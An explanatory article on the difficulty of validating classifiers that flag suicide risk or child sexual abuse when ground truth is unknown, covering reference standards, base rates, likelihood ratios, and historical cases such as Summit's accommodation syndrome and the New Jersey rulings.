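# Validating AI classifiers of rare human states when the truth is unknown or disputed

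## What it means to validate a classifier without knowing the truth

A classifier is a computer program that sorts cases into categories. Some classifiers use what a person writes or does to estimate whether that person is suicidal, psychotic, a victim of abuse or planning violence. Schools and health services use such programs to decide whom to check on. Validating a classifier means finding out how often it is right. This is straightforward for many programs. For example, anyone can test a program that reads handwritten digits by looking at the digits. A condition such as suicidal intent can't be checked by looking, which changes what an accuracy figure can mean.

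*Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* (Bloom, Treves and colleagues, 2026) collected what adolescents at raised risk of suicide typed on their phones and searched it for a list of suicide-related words and phrases. One of these is "kms", short for "kill myself", which turns up in both "missed the bus kms" and "thinking about kms". Most readers would take the first message for a joke and worry about the second, and they would probably be right more often than not. But neither message is enough to tell whether its writer is suicidal, because a teenager who jokes about a missed bus can also be suicidal, and one who is "thinking about kms" may be exaggerating to a friend.

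The study's accuracy figures measure only how well the word list matched human readings of the text. Trained raters read 171,468 entries from 22 of the teenagers and marked 749 as suicide-related. The word list caught 86% of those 749, and 57% of the entries it flagged were ones the raters had marked. Staff then reviewed the 8,247 entries that the list had flagged in one larger group. They judged 53% to be about suicide, and of these an estimated 14.5% expressed a current, active suicidal thought or act of the writer's own that did not seem to be a joke or hyperbole. Staff made this last distinction by reading the tone of the entries. Bloom and colleagues point out that it is not a clinical assessment of risk, and that nobody yet knows which kinds of suicidal language, if any, predict short-term danger.

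GPT-4o mini, a small language model from 2024, did poorly at the same sorting. Today's models may well do better, but when a better model and the human coders disagree about a message, somebody still has to decide which made the mistake.

### Five terms

The *target state* is the state that a classifier's makers want it to detect in a person, in this case being suicidal at the time of writing. A *behavioral indicator* is an observable behavior treated as evidence of the target state, whether an expert chose it or a model learned it. Writing the phrase "thinking about kms" is one, and typing it at three in the morning might be another. *Ground truth* is whether the writer actually was suicidal, regardless of what anyone believes.

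Evaluators rarely have ground truth, so they score the classifier against a *reference standard*: a judgment or record that takes its place. *Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026) is unusually open about using psychiatrists' judgment as its reference standard. One psychiatrist used a four-level severity scale to rate 516 posts from a Reddit forum about suicide. Two more psychiatrists rated 20 of the posts, and no two ratings of the same post differed by more than one level. That is decent evidence that clinicians can apply the same written rule in the same way. But the psychiatrists had only the text, so their agreement is not evidence of what state the writers were in. Krishnan and colleagues also warn against confusing the risk to a writer with the harmfulness of a text. A post that urges others to kill themselves may come from someone in no danger, and a classifier can be good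 at finding harmful posts but bad at finding writers at risk, or the reverse.

A *proxy label* is a recorded event or judgment that stands in for the target state in training or test data. *RSD-15K* (2025), a collection of social media posts for suicide-risk research, gives the label "Attempt" to any post that mentions a past suicide attempt, whether or not the author has suicidal thoughts now. A post about surviving an attempt ten years ago therefore gets the same label as a post about surviving one last night. Garg, Rao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Before the Labels* that hospital records also contain documented judgments and should not be treated as ground truth. In the dataset they examined, annotators could mark a patient's intent as "unsure", but the software built on that dataset merged "unsure" with "negative". A model that answered "not suicidal" where the notes left the question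 open would be marked correct.

### The basic accuracy measures

Suppose for a moment that ground truth is available. A classifier reads one message from each of 100 people, 10 of whom are suicidal.

| | Suicidal | Not suicidal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 (true positives, TP) | 9 (false positives, FP) | 17 |
| Not flagged | 2 (false negatives, FN) | 81 (true negatives, TN) | 83 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

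All the usual measures come from these four counts.

| Measure | Meaning | Formula | Here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of the people assessed who are in the target state | (TP + FN) / everyone | 10/100 = 10% |
| Sensitivity | Share of people in the target state whom the test flags | TP / (TP + FN) | 8/10 = 80% |
| Specificity | Share of people not in the target state whom the test leaves unflagged | TN / (TN + FP) | 81/90 = 90% |
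| Positive predictive value | Share of flagged people who are in the target state | TP / (TP + FP) | 8/17 = 47% |
| Likelihood ratio of a flag | How many times more common a flag is among people in the target state than among others | sensitivity / (1 − specificity) | 0.80/0.10 = 8 |

Computer scientists call sensitivity "recall" and positive predictive value "precision". Both matter to the person who gets flagged, but they measure different things. This classifier finds 80% of the suicidal people, yet more than half of its flags are wrong. Positive predictive value also depends on the base rate, through Bayes' rule, so a figure from a psychiatric clinic does not apply to a school.

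The rows of the first table are always known, because they record whether the program raised a flag, but the columns require ground truth. If evaluators fill the columns from a reference standard, "sensitivity" becomes the rate at which the classifier flags cases labeled positive under that standard, which can be higher or lower than its true sensitivity. In *A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk*, a 2023 study of text-based crisis counseling, researchers reread the classifier's errors and found legitimate signs of higher risk in many conversations that had counted as false positives. The labels for those conversations may have been wrong. But rereading only the errors can only improve a classifier's score, because it leaves out cases where the model and the label agreed and were both wrong.

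A classifier's measured performance can depend heavily on how the columns are filled, as one working system shows. Swaminathan, López and colleagues (2023), in *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention*, tested a detector of crisis messages at Cerebral, an online mental health provider. It ran on 102,471 patient messages in October 2022, with a reported sensitivity of 0.975. A "true" crisis was a message that warranted a crisis specialist's attention. Specialists labeled every message the system flagged. For the roughly 100,000 unflagged messages, the evaluators counted the crises that staff noticed and reported during their ordinary work, and presumed the rest were negative. Their failure analysis covers 17 misses.

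The presumption has some basis, because company policy required staff to pass on every crisis message. But the system caught only about 540 crisis messages, so if staff had overlooked one crisis in every thousand unflagged messages, the true sensitivity would be about 0.82. The reported specificity of 0.970 applies only to the 9,795 messages that got through a keyword filter. Across all the messages, the same flags give a specificity of about 0.997, because most messages were plainly harmless and adding easy negatives makes any classifier look more specific.

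### Why the truth is missing

One reason is that nobody can observe the state. McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues (2019), in *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide*, pooled 71 studies that had recorded whether people expressed suicidal thoughts and whether they later died by suicide. Outside psychiatric settings, nearly 80% of those who died had not expressed suicidal thoughts when assessed; among psychiatric patients, a little over half had not. These are rough averages, because results varied enormously across studies. Some of these people presumably hid what they were thinking. Others may not have been suicidal yet, since many of the studies followed people for years. The data cannot separate the two groups. If self-report were the reference standard, correctly flagging someone who hid suicidal thoughts would count as a false positive.

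Experts also disagree about what counts as the state, and even perfect access to someone's mind would not settle that disagreement. *Lost in Translation* (Hughes and Pitman, 2026) compared uses of the term "suicidal behavior". The World Health Organization's disease classification uses it only for preparations, such as buying a gun or stockpiling medication, and not for attempts. A diagnosis proposed for the American psychiatric manual covers people who have attempted suicide within two years, and excludes preparations. Someone who is stockpiling pills but has never attempted suicide meets the first definition but not the second. Some studies also count suicidal thoughts as suicidal behavior.

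The same problem occurs in clinics. *Detecting suicidality among adolescent outpatients* (2008) compared clinicians' assessments with a structured interview. Clinicians reported suicidal thoughts in some patients when the interview did not, and more than a third of those patients had thoughts of death. Whether the clinicians were wrong about them depends on whether thoughts of death count as suicidal thoughts.

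How much experts disagree seems to depend on what they are judging. The psychiatrists in Krishnan and colleagues' small check agreed closely, using a written rule that defined each level. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) also gave three psychiatrists a shared rubric, and had them rate 360 AI-written replies to invented messages about mental health problems. Agreement was poor throughout and worst on suicide and self-harm. In interviews, the psychiatrists gave coherent reasons based on different clinical philosophies, such as prioritizing safety or engagement with the patient. They were judging replies, not whether anyone was suicidal, so the result bears on classifiers only indirectly. It does suggest that averaging several experts' ratings won't always bring an evaluator closer to the truth, because there may be no single fact that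 the experts are all estimating.

The last reason is that acting on a flag changes the outcome, or hides what it would have been. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, give the example of a model that predicts HIV infection. A doctor sees the alert and prescribes preventive medication, and the patient stays healthy. The records then show an alert with no infection after it, which counts as a false positive, so the model looks worse the more harm it prevents. In one of their simulations, the model stayed the same, but when clinicians' rate of intervention rose by 16 percentage points, its apparent sensitivity was off by about 40% and its apparent positive predictive value by about 65%. Acting on a prediction can also help make it come true. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025) analyzes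 models that stay accurate while their use hurts people, as when doctors withhold treatment from a patient with a poor forecast and the patient then does poorly.

When someone flagged as a suicide risk survives, it is usually unclear whether the flag saved them or they were never going to act. Education Week (2021) reported that Gaggle, a company that monitors students' accounts, put the number of lives it had saved in a single year at 1,408, based on reports from school districts and on flagged content with a clear suicide plan. That count could include students who wrote down a plan but would never have acted on it. Reason's *Does Spying on Laptops Really Prevent High School Suicides* (2024) describes a family whom police woke in the night because of a poem the daughter had written years before. She was in no danger, but if the poem had read like a plan, the visit could have been counted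 as a life saved.

### Rarity and high stakes

Rare states make each of these problems harder. To find what a classifier missed, someone has to read what it did not flag. In Bloom and colleagues' group of younger, less acutely ill children, raters read 54,221 entries to find 34 about suicide, and an estimate of sensitivity from 34 entries is imprecise even if every label is correct. Disputed cases also have a larger effect when a state is rare. Suppose 10 people in 1,000 are suicidal by anyone's definition and another 20 have thoughts of death that only some clinicians would count. Including those 20 triples the number of cases.

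When deaths are rare, prevention is also hard to distinguish from chance. The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides* reports on a district that had averaged two student suicides a year before it adopted monitoring software. The vendor credits its product with bringing the number to zero. At an average of two a year, about one year in seven would have none by chance alone. A longer run of zeros would be harder to attribute to chance, but other changes in the district could still explain it.

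High stakes change how people report their own state and how others label it. Someone who expects an honest answer to bring a police visit has a reason not to give one, and teenagers already write "sewerslide" for suicide to get past monitoring. Fear of missing a death also leads people to define cases more broadly. At Cerebral, ambiguous messages such as "I need help" counted as crises, and the staff decided that one missed crisis was as bad as 20 false alarms. That is a sensible rule for deciding whom to call first, but the resulting labels reflect how cautious the staff wanted to be as well as how the patient was.

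Hardly anyone will ignore a flag just to see what happens. Ansari and colleagues consider withholding alerts for randomly chosen patients, which would allow a fair estimate of accuracy, but they note the ethical objection that those patients may come to harm. That objection is very hard to answer when the predicted outcome is death.

### The precedent of child sexual abuse

Forensic psychologists faced this combination of problems long before machine learning researchers did. For decades, clinicians, social workers and courts have tried to tell from a child's behavior, such as nightmares or sexualized play, whether someone has sexually abused the child. Abuse happens in private, and many children say nothing about it for years. Medical examinations are usually inconclusive, because many acts leave no injury and many injuries heal. Professionals disagree about how much evidence a finding requires.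 A suspicion leads to interviews, therapy and sometimes removal from the home, any of which can alter what the child says and does.

A missed case can leave a child with the abuser, and a false positive can break up a family or send an innocent person to prison. Professionals also relied on many of the indicators for years before researchers tested them properly, so the field has a long record of confident use that can be compared with test results. AI systems mostly lack such a record so far.

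Many of those results counted against the indicators, but they give no reason to think that abuse is negligible or that children's allegations are false. Child sexual abuse is common enough to be a serious problem in any country, and a failed indicator is uninformative. If a behavior is as common among other children as among abused children, its likelihood ratio is 1, and seeing it does not change the probability of abuse. The abuse may still have happened, but evidence for or against it has to come from somewhere else.

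## Behavioral signs of child sexual abuse and what testing found

Most behavioral signs of sexual abuse began as descriptions of children in treatment. Therapists noticed that many of the children they believed to be victims had nightmares, wet the bed, clung to adults or played in sexual ways, and they recorded these behaviors so that colleagues would know what to expect. Other professionals then used the lists to identify victims, reasoning that if victims have nightmares, a child with nightmares may be a victim. London, Bruck and colleagues (2005) point out in *Disclosure of Child Sexual Abuse* that by 1982 one published model of how victims behave came with a checklist of 20 supposed indicators.

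A therapist who sees only victims can learn how common nightmares are among victims but not among other children, and calculating a likelihood ratio requires both numbers. Suppose 40% of victims and 20% of other children have nightmares. The likelihood ratio is then 2, and nightmares would raise a 10% probability of abuse to only about 18%. A sign that is more common among abused children is therefore far from enough to identify them unless it is also very rare among other children.

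The lists also depended on therapists being right about who the victims were. If a therapist had relied partly on nightmares to decide who had been abused, nightmares would be common among the children that therapist identified as victims, whether or not abuse causes nightmares.

### General symptom lists

Kendall-Tackett, Williams and Finkelhor (1993), in *Impact of sexual abuse on children*, reviewed 45 studies and found that sexually abused children had more symptoms than other children. Abuse accounted for 15% to 45% of the variation in symptoms. The most frequent symptoms were fears, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), behavior problems, sexualized behavior and poor self-esteem.

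But no single symptom occurred in a majority of the abused children, and about a third of them had no symptoms. Some of that third may have had problems that nobody measured, but a checklist that counted any measured symptom as a positive result would still have missed about one victim in three. It would also have flagged many frightened or unhappy children who had not been abused. About two thirds of the victims recovered to some degree within 12 to 18 months, so a child who first sees a clinician two years later may look fine. Kendall-Tackett and colleagues concluded that sexually abused children show no specific syndrome.

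Direct tests of accuracy were still scarce 20 years later. In *Is early detection of abused children possible*, Bailhache, Leroy and colleagues (2013) searched for studies that had measured how well any instrument identifies abused children. They found 13 usable studies among 2,280 references, four of them on sexual abuse. No study met more than eight of their quality criteria, and there was no gold standard for checking the reference standards. They excluded several studies that drew comparison groups from the general population without checking whether those children had also been abused. One of the few instruments with high sensitivity was an interview that asked parents about twelve symptoms, but its specificity was below 90%.

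### Why a group difference does not diagnose a child

Newer research has strengthened the evidence that sexual abuse does serious psychological harm. In a 2025 meta-analysis of 126 studies covering more than 29,000 victims, the average victim scored 0.93 standard deviations higher than the average non-victim on measures of PTSD. That is a large effect by the usual conventions of psychology. A randomly chosen victim would score higher than a randomly chosen non-victim about three times in four.

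That still makes for a poor test. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, with averages 0.93 standard deviations apart, a cutoff that leaves 90% of non-victims unflagged would flag only 36% of victims, for a likelihood ratio of 3.6. With the cutoff halfway between the two averages, sensitivity and specificity would both be 68%, and the likelihood ratio about 2. The curves overlap too much for any cutoff to separate the groups well. The results also varied widely between studies, so the average may not apply to a particular clinic.

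Using an actual diagnosis of PTSD instead of a score doesn't solve the problem. Only about 34% of the victims in the pooled studies had one, and other traumas cause PTSD too. Using a diagnosis of PTSD *from sexual abuse* as evidence of abuse is also circular, because PTSD by definition requires a traumatic event and the clinician has already accepted that the abuse happened. The researchers who pooled the studies suggest that PTSD could be the central evidence in around 40% of court cases, provided that the evaluator establishes a causal link to the alleged abuse and rules out faking and other stressful events. But an evaluator can rule out only the other events he or she knows about, and can't tell from symptoms alone which event caused them. The researchers do warn that a lack of psychological harm is no evidence that abuse did not occur.

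### Sexualized behavior

Sexual behavior seems a more promising sign than nightmares because it is obviously connected to sexual abuse. The psychologist William Friedrich developed a 38-item checklist of sexual behaviors in children aged 2 to 12. *Child Sexual Behavior Inventory* (2001) compared the scores of 1,114 children from the general population, 620 sexually abused children and 577 psychiatric outpatients. The abused children showed more sexual behavior, and the groups differed on every item, even after the researchers controlled for age, sex, family income and the mother's education.

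*Diagnostic Utility of Sexual Behavior Problems in Diagnosing Sexual Abuse* (Drach, Wientzen and Ricci, 2001) tested the checklist on 247 children whom a forensic clinic had evaluated for suspected abuse. A team assessed each child without using the checklist, and found evidence of sexual abuse in 25% of cases and no evidence in 61%. Checklist scores were unrelated to the team's conclusions, and children without evidence of abuse were just as likely to have high scores as the others.

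The two results are compatible because the comparison groups were different. Friedrich's checklist separated victims from ordinary children. The children at the clinic were there because somebody already suspected abuse, and they had high rates of both sexual and other behavior problems. Presumably sexual behavior had often raised the suspicion, and if so, it could hardly distinguish among these children. The team's conclusions were only a reference standard, and mistakes in them could have hidden a weak relationship, though they are less likely to have hidden a strong one.

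A case in Amsterdam gave researchers a rare chance to compare children's behavior with something close to ground truth. In 2010 a daycare worker confessed to sexually abusing 87 young children, and police found images of many of the acts. Before police had identified the victims, doctors asked parents about their children's behavior. Vrolijk-Bosschaart, Brilleslijper-Kater and colleagues (2019), in *A Descriptive Mixed-Methods Analysis of Sexual Behavior and Knowledge*, later compared the parents' answers with the police findings for 120 children under seven.

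| | Confirmed victims (54) | Suspected only (66) |
|---|---|---|
| Parents reported any sexual behavior or knowledge | 15 (28%) | 33 (50%) |
| The behavior was worrisome or very worrisome | 7 (13%) | 11 (17%) |

Sexual behavior was less common among the confirmed victims than among the children who were only suspected victims. This should not count as evidence that abuse reduces such behavior, because some of the suspected children may have been victims whom the police did not identify, and there was no group of children above suspicion. The confirmed victims were also very young, typically about one when the abuse started. The figure for confirmed victims is more informative than the difference between the groups. Parents of 72% of them reported no sexual behavior, so a clinician who waited for this sign would have missed most of the victims.

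Eighteen of the 120 children (15%) showed worrisome behavior. The paper's abstract gives the share as 37% because it counts only the 48 children whose parents had reported something. Vrolijk-Bosschaart and colleagues advise clinicians to pay particular attention to sexual behavior, but they also write that no specific sexual behavior indicates abuse. One reason they give for the advice is that it helps find children who need treatment, and it is easier to defend for that purpose than as a way to find victims.

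### Dolls and drawings

Some young children lack the words to describe abuse, so interviewers gave them dolls with genitals and looked for signs of it in their play. The theory was that a child who undressed the dolls, touched their genitals or posed them in intercourse was acting out experience. When researchers gave the same dolls to children with no known history of abuse, many of them also undressed the dolls and handled the genitals. Far fewer posed the dolls in intercourse, but some did. Undressing the dolls or touching their genitals is therefore almost worthless as a sign of abuse. Posing them in intercourse may be some evidence of abuse, but most victims don't do it, and other children can learn about sex from films or siblings. Dolls can also influence what a child says. According to London and colleagues, therapy sessions in which children act out events with dolls and props can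 make their reports less accurate.

Clinicians also asked children to draw a person and looked for supposed signs of abuse, such as drawn genitals, missing hands and heavy shading. Researchers found differences between groups in some studies, but these seldom replicated, and no scoring system became a dependable test. Researchers have nevertheless since trained a neural network on drawings.

In a picture interview, psychologists in Amsterdam showed children 14 drawings of everyday scenes, some with nudity, and asked what was going on. The method had some support from earlier research, which found that abused children avoided the sexual meaning of such pictures more than other children did. But the Amsterdam interviewers noted a wide range of reactions as salient. One girl became giggly and agitated, one boy concentrated on the genitals, and another fell silent. Vrolijk-Bosschaart and colleagues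 say that nobody had yet validated the interview as a way to tell abused from non-abused children.

### The medical sign in Cleveland

Physical signs can fail in the same way as behavioral ones. In 1986 two pediatricians in Leeds, England, drew attention to reflex anal dilatation, in which the anus opens when an examiner gently parts the buttocks, after seeing it in children they believed had been anally abused. In the first half of 1987, two other pediatricians, in the county of Cleveland, diagnosed sexual abuse in 121 children, relying heavily on this sign in many cases. Social workers took many of the children from their parents, sometimes in the middle of the night, and the hospital ran out of room for them.

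Nobody knew then how often the sign occurs in other children. A public inquiry under the judge Elizabeth Butler-Sloss concluded in 1988 that the sign was suspicious and warranted further investigation, but was not by itself evidence of anal abuse. The following year, the American pediatrician John McCann and colleagues published examinations of children screened to exclude abuse. About half showed some anal dilatation, but McCann's team watched for several minutes, longer than the doctors in Cleveland usually did, and wide dilatation with no stool present was rare. The value of the sign therefore depends heavily on how an examiner defines it. Most of the Cleveland children eventually went home, but it was not the inquiry's job to decide which of them were victims, and nobody can calculate how often the two doctors were right.

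Doctors still use anal dilatation as a sign of abuse, but with more conditions attached. The British guideline that the Amsterdam doctors followed lists dilatation when no stool is present among the anal signs of abuse. In *Physical symptoms in very young children assessed for sexual abuse* (2017), the Amsterdam team reported physical findings for the 54 confirmed victims, 17 of whom had suffered anal or vaginal penetration. The doctors found no fresh or healed injury in any child with a recorded examination. On average, more than a year had passed since the last abuse, which probably explains much of this. A normal examination so long afterwards is very weak evidence for or against abuse.

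The doctors reported unusual behavior during the examination in 15 of the children. It was more common among victims of penetration (47%) than among the other victims (19%), a difference that could reflect what those children had gone through. But the team had no examinations of non-abused children to compare with, and many small children dislike having a stranger undress them. The doctors also applied the term "unusual" very loosely. They found panic and withdrawal worrisome, but also the behavior of a six-year-old who cooperated and got into the right position without instructions.

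### Summit's accommodation syndrome

The most influential account of how victims behave went much further in this direction. Roland Summit, a psychiatrist in Los Angeles County, advised treatment programs for abused children and gave lectures on what he had learned there. Summit (1983), in *Child Sexual Abuse Accommodation Syndrome*, set out to explain behavior that made adults disbelieve children. As he saw it, most adults expected a real victim to resist, to tell someone soon and to stick to the story. A child who did none of this looked like a liar. He described five features of abuse:

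1. *Secrecy.* The abuse happens when the child is alone with the adult, and the child tells nobody.
2. *Helplessness.* The child can't resist an adult who has power over them and whom they often trust.
3. *Entrapment and accommodation.* The child learns to live with continuing abuse. Some children harm themselves or break the law, and others become model students.
4. *Delayed, conflicted and unconvincing disclosure.* If the child tells at all, it is often years later, perhaps during a family quarrel.
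5. *Retraction.* Under pressure from the family, the child takes the accusation back.

As an explanation, this requires only that many victims deny abuse. If they do, a denial does not settle the question, and an adult who treats it as decisive will leave some victims without help. Denial is a sign of abuse only if victims deny it more often than other children do. This is almost certainly false, because nearly every child who has not been abused will say so when asked.

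Suppose half of abused children deny abuse when asked, and 95% of other children do. A denial then has a likelihood ratio of 0.50/0.95, or about 0.53, and is mild evidence against abuse. A disclosure has a likelihood ratio of 0.50/0.05, or 10, and is strong evidence for it. No choice of numbers can make both answers evidence for abuse, because disclosures and denials must add up to 100% within each group. If abused children disclose abuse more often than other children, they must deny it less often.

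In practice, professionals treated both disclosure and denial as evidence of abuse. Summit repeated a maxim among counselors and investigators that children never make up explicit accounts of sexual abuse, which made a disclosure close to proof. He also described retraction as normal, so a child who took back an accusation was still behaving like a victim. London and colleagues quote experts who went further and distrusted children who disclosed easily. In a 2002 English case, an expert testified that an account with a beginning, middle and end would have impressed her less, because the abused preschoolers she saw usually gave flat denials or fragments. In a 2001 American case, a prosecutor asked his own expert whether a full description in the first interview would be suspicious, and the expert said yes.

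At the trial of Margaret Kelly Michaels, a New Jersey daycare worker, an expert told the jury that the children's behavior was consistent with Summit's syndrome. The jury convicted Michaels of 115 counts of sexual abuse involving 20 children. She spent five years in prison before an appeals court overturned the conviction, partly because the testimony had used the syndrome to diagnose abuse.

Summit himself objected to this use in *Abuse of the Child Sexual Abuse Accommodation Syndrome* (1992). He called his theory "a clinical opinion, not a scientific instrument" and wrote that "pattern" might have been a better word, since "syndrome" sounds like a diagnosis. He had never meant that all victims behave this way or that the behavior shows abuse. In the original article, nine years earlier, he had claimed a partly statistical basis for the theory, but London and colleagues note that the article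 contained no data.

### Do abused children deny it when asked?

How strongly a child's denial counts as evidence against abuse depends on how often abused children deny it. London and colleagues first looked at 11 surveys in which adults who reported childhood abuse said whether they had told anyone at the time. In most of the surveys, only about a third had told anyone before adulthood. If the adults remembered correctly, Summit was right that children often keep abuse secret.

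But many of the children who kept quiet had not been asked about abuse. London and colleagues therefore looked at studies of children whom professionals had interviewed about suspected abuse. The share who disclosed ranged from 24% to 96%, and the strength of the evidence of abuse seemed to explain much of the spread. In one study, 7% of the children disclosed when doctors considered abuse unfounded, 8% when they considered it possible, 59% when probable and 76% when definite. Retractions ranged from 4% to 27% and were generally rarest where the diagnosis was most certain. London and colleagues concluded that most abused children tell when someone asks them directly, and few take it back.

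They gave little weight to the study that professionals most often cited for the opposite view. In that study, 72% of 116 children had at first denied abuse. The two therapists who wrote it chose the cases from their own practice without explaining how, and the sample probably included children who described satanic rituals for which investigators never found physical evidence. One of the therapists had testified that she did not believe children who told her that nothing had happened. Some of the first denials may have been true, and suggestive interviewing may have produced the later disclosures.

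Lyon (2007) replied in *False Denials* that the better-looking studies were biased in the other direction. Adults often first suspect abuse because the child has said something, so children who keep denying it never get into a study, which Lyon calls suspicion bias. Authorities also rely on disclosure to decide which cases are genuine, so a sample of officially confirmed cases will contain few children who denied abuse. He calls this substantiation bias. In the study with the 96% disclosure rate, at least 72% of the children had already told somebody before the interview. The steady rise from 7% to 76% has the same weakness, because the doctors had used the child's account to decide how certain they were. London and colleagues acknowledged this circularity but thought that cases with outside evidence, such as confessions or medical findings, supported their conclusion. Lyon answered that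 a child's disclosure can prompt a confession, and vice versa.

To avoid both biases, Lyon looked for children whose abuse came to light through a medical test. In the study he relied on most, a hospital had found sexually transmitted diseases in 28 girls who had come in with physical complaints. Nobody had suspected abuse, and the researchers excluded children young enough to have caught the disease at birth. When a social worker interviewed the girls, 12 (43%) disclosed abuse. The rate was 63% among girls whose parents accepted that abuse was possible and 17% among the rest. Lyon also found similar older reports, including one from 1941 in which only 35% of girls with gonorrhea between the age of six and puberty admitted to sexual contact.

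London and colleagues thought the 28 girls might be unusually unwilling to disclose abuse, and pointed out that few victims have such diseases. Lyon convincingly answers the first point by noting that nobody had questioned these girls before, so they could not have been a group left over after others had disclosed. It is harder to say whether they resemble other victims. With only 28 girls, sampling error alone means the true disclosure rate could be anywhere from about a quarter to three fifths.

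The disagreement has large practical consequences, which can be estimated by assuming that practically all non-abused children deny abuse. If 4% of victims deny it, as in the study with the highest disclosure rate, a denial divides the odds of abuse by 25, and an interviewer who keeps pressing mostly risks a false accusation. If 57% of victims deny it, as the girls in the hospital did, a denial cuts the odds by less than half, and closing the case because of it would be a mistake. The best evidence does not settle which figure is closer for the typical child. But a denial lowers the odds of abuse under either figure, so it is not a sign of abuse even if Lyon is entirely right.

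### The New Jersey ruling

Both sides of this debate appeared in a New Jersey courtroom in 2017. The state's Supreme Court had accepted expert testimony about the syndrome in 1993. It described Summit's article as a scientific study, although Summit had written a year earlier that it was not one. The court forbade experts to use the syndrome as proof of abuse and allowed them only to explain to jurors why a real victim might behave in surprising ways. For the next 25 years, it refined the rules for such testimony without re-examining the science.

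The New Jersey Supreme Court finally did so in *State v. J.L.G.* (2018). The defendant's stepdaughter had said nothing for more than a year while he abused her, and an expert on the syndrome testified at his trial. The Supreme Court sent the case back for a four-day hearing on whether scientists generally accept the theory. Lyon was one of the state's experts, and Maggie Bruck, who had written the 2005 review with London, testified for the defense.

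The court found that nobody had validated the five-part theory as a whole. Helplessness described the obvious fact that children can't defend themselves against adults, not a behavior. Accommodation covered everything from setting fires to being an honor student, so every victim fit it. Experts disagreed about how often victims retract true accusations and had no consensus on false denials. Bruck testified that denial and retraction may be more common among non-abused children than among abused ones. The judge at the hearing doubted that the syndrome could even educate a jury if its features were equally common in non-abused children.

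The court accepted only delayed disclosure. It cited a 1994 study in which about 75% of victims had not told anyone within a year of the first abuse, and a 2008 update by London and colleagues, which again found that most adult survivors had kept silent as children. The American Civil Liberties Union objected that nobody had shown that abuse *causes* delay. The court replied that it was enough for scientists to agree that many real victims delay. That standard is right for answering a defense lawyer who argues that a real victim would have spoken up sooner. The fact that many real victims wait refutes that argument, however long other children take to report other things. The comparison with other children would matter if a prosecutor offered the delay as evidence of abuse.

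Even on a child's delay in reporting abuse, the court now allows expert testimony only when jurors could not understand the child's reasons by themselves. This girl's reasons were easy to understand, since her stepfather had threatened her with a gun. She had also recorded one of the assaults on her phone, and the court upheld his convictions because the evidence against him was overwhelming without the expert. Other cases rested on less evidence. In *State v. G.E.P.* (2020), the court applied its new rule to appeals that were already under way and reversed three of the four convictions before it, David Porter of the Associated Press reported. At the time of the 2018 ruling, forty other states still allowed testimony about the syndrome for some purpose.

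## Why rare states produce many false alarms

Bayes' rule, which relates positive predictive value to the base rate, is easiest to use with odds. The odds of abuse are the probability that a child is a victim divided by the probability that the child is not. A probability of 50% equals odds of 1, and 5% equals odds of 5/95, or about 0.053. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back into a probability.

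Let A mean that a child is a victim, N that the child is not, and S that the child shows some sign. Victims with the sign make up a share P(A) × P(S|A) of all children, where P(S|A) is the probability of the sign among victims. Non-victims with the sign make up a share P(N) × P(S|N). Among the children who show the sign, the odds of abuse are the first share divided by the second:

P(A|S) / P(N|S) = [P(A) / P(N)] × [P(S|A) / P(S|N)]

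The odds after the evidence equal the odds before it (the first bracket) times the likelihood ratio (the second bracket).

### A twelve-symptom checklist

One of the more accurate instruments in the review by Bailhache and colleagues is a parent interview about twelve symptoms, such as trouble getting to sleep, falling school performance and an unusual interest in sex. Three or more symptoms count as a positive result. In a 1997 study of 74 boys, the interview had a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 88%, so the likelihood ratio of a positive result is 0.91/0.12, or about 7.6.

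| Base rate | Odds before | Odds after | Positive predictive value | Correct and false flags per 1,000 boys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 7.6 | 88% | 455 and 60 |
| 5% | 0.053 | 0.40 | 29% | 46 and 114 |
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.077 | 7% | 9 and 119 |

The checklist has the same sensitivity and specificity in all three rows. But at a base rate of 1%, there are 990 non-victims to flag by mistake and only 10 victims to find. For half the flags to be right at that base rate, the checklist could flag no more than about 1 in 110 non-victims, a specificity of about 99%.

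A negative result is more dependable. At a base rate of 5%, a boy with fewer than three symptoms has about a 0.5% chance of being a victim, but his chance was already low before the test.

The accuracy figures are also imprecise because they come from only 74 boys. The 95% confidence intervals run from 71% to 99% for sensitivity and from 77% to 96% for specificity. At a base rate of 5%, the lower ends of both intervals give a positive predictive value of 14%, and the upper ends give 57%.

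### Accuracy depends on the comparison group

Even the middle figures are probably too favorable. The study recruited some of the boys at routine checkups, used different methods in different groups to decide who was a victim, and did not set the cutoff of three symptoms in advance. Bailhache and colleagues warn that studies of this design can overstate accuracy because they leave out children whose abuse is hard to diagnose.

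Specificity is an average over the non-victims the researchers tested. Suppose the checklist flags 5% of untroubled boys and 40% of boys who are unhappy for some other reason, such as bullying or a divorce. If one non-victim in five is unhappy, the checklist flags 12% of non-victims, which matches the published specificity of 88%. At a clinic where every boy is unhappy, it would flag 40% of non-victims, and its likelihood ratio would drop from 7.6 to 2.3. If 25% of the boys there were victims, the positive predictive value would be 43%, compared with the 72% expected from the published specificity.

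Friedrich's inventory of sexual behavior shows how large this effect can be. Bailhache and colleagues put both its sensitivity and its specificity at 50% among the children at the forensic clinic that tested it, which is no better than chance.

Suicide research has the same problem. *Navigating extreme class imbalance in suicide risk prediction* (Kitchen, Belouali and colleagues, 2026) compared the health records of 1,944 people in Maryland who died by suicide with those of three other groups. The likelihood ratios in brackets are calculated from the paper's counts.

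| Diagnosis on record | Suicides | Other deaths | Living hospital patients | Living insured patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depressive disorder | 40.3% | 35.4% (1.1) | 5.2% (7.8) | 4.3% (9.4) |
| Suicidal thoughts or attempt | 18.2% | 5.4% (3.4) | 1.0% (18) | 0.01% (about 1,400) |

A diagnosis of depression was nearly eight times as common among people who died by suicide as among living hospital patients, but hardly more common than among people who died of other causes. The figure of 1,400 is implausibly good. The researchers could not reliably link the insured patients to their hospital records, so many suicidal thoughts and attempts in that group are probably missing from the data.

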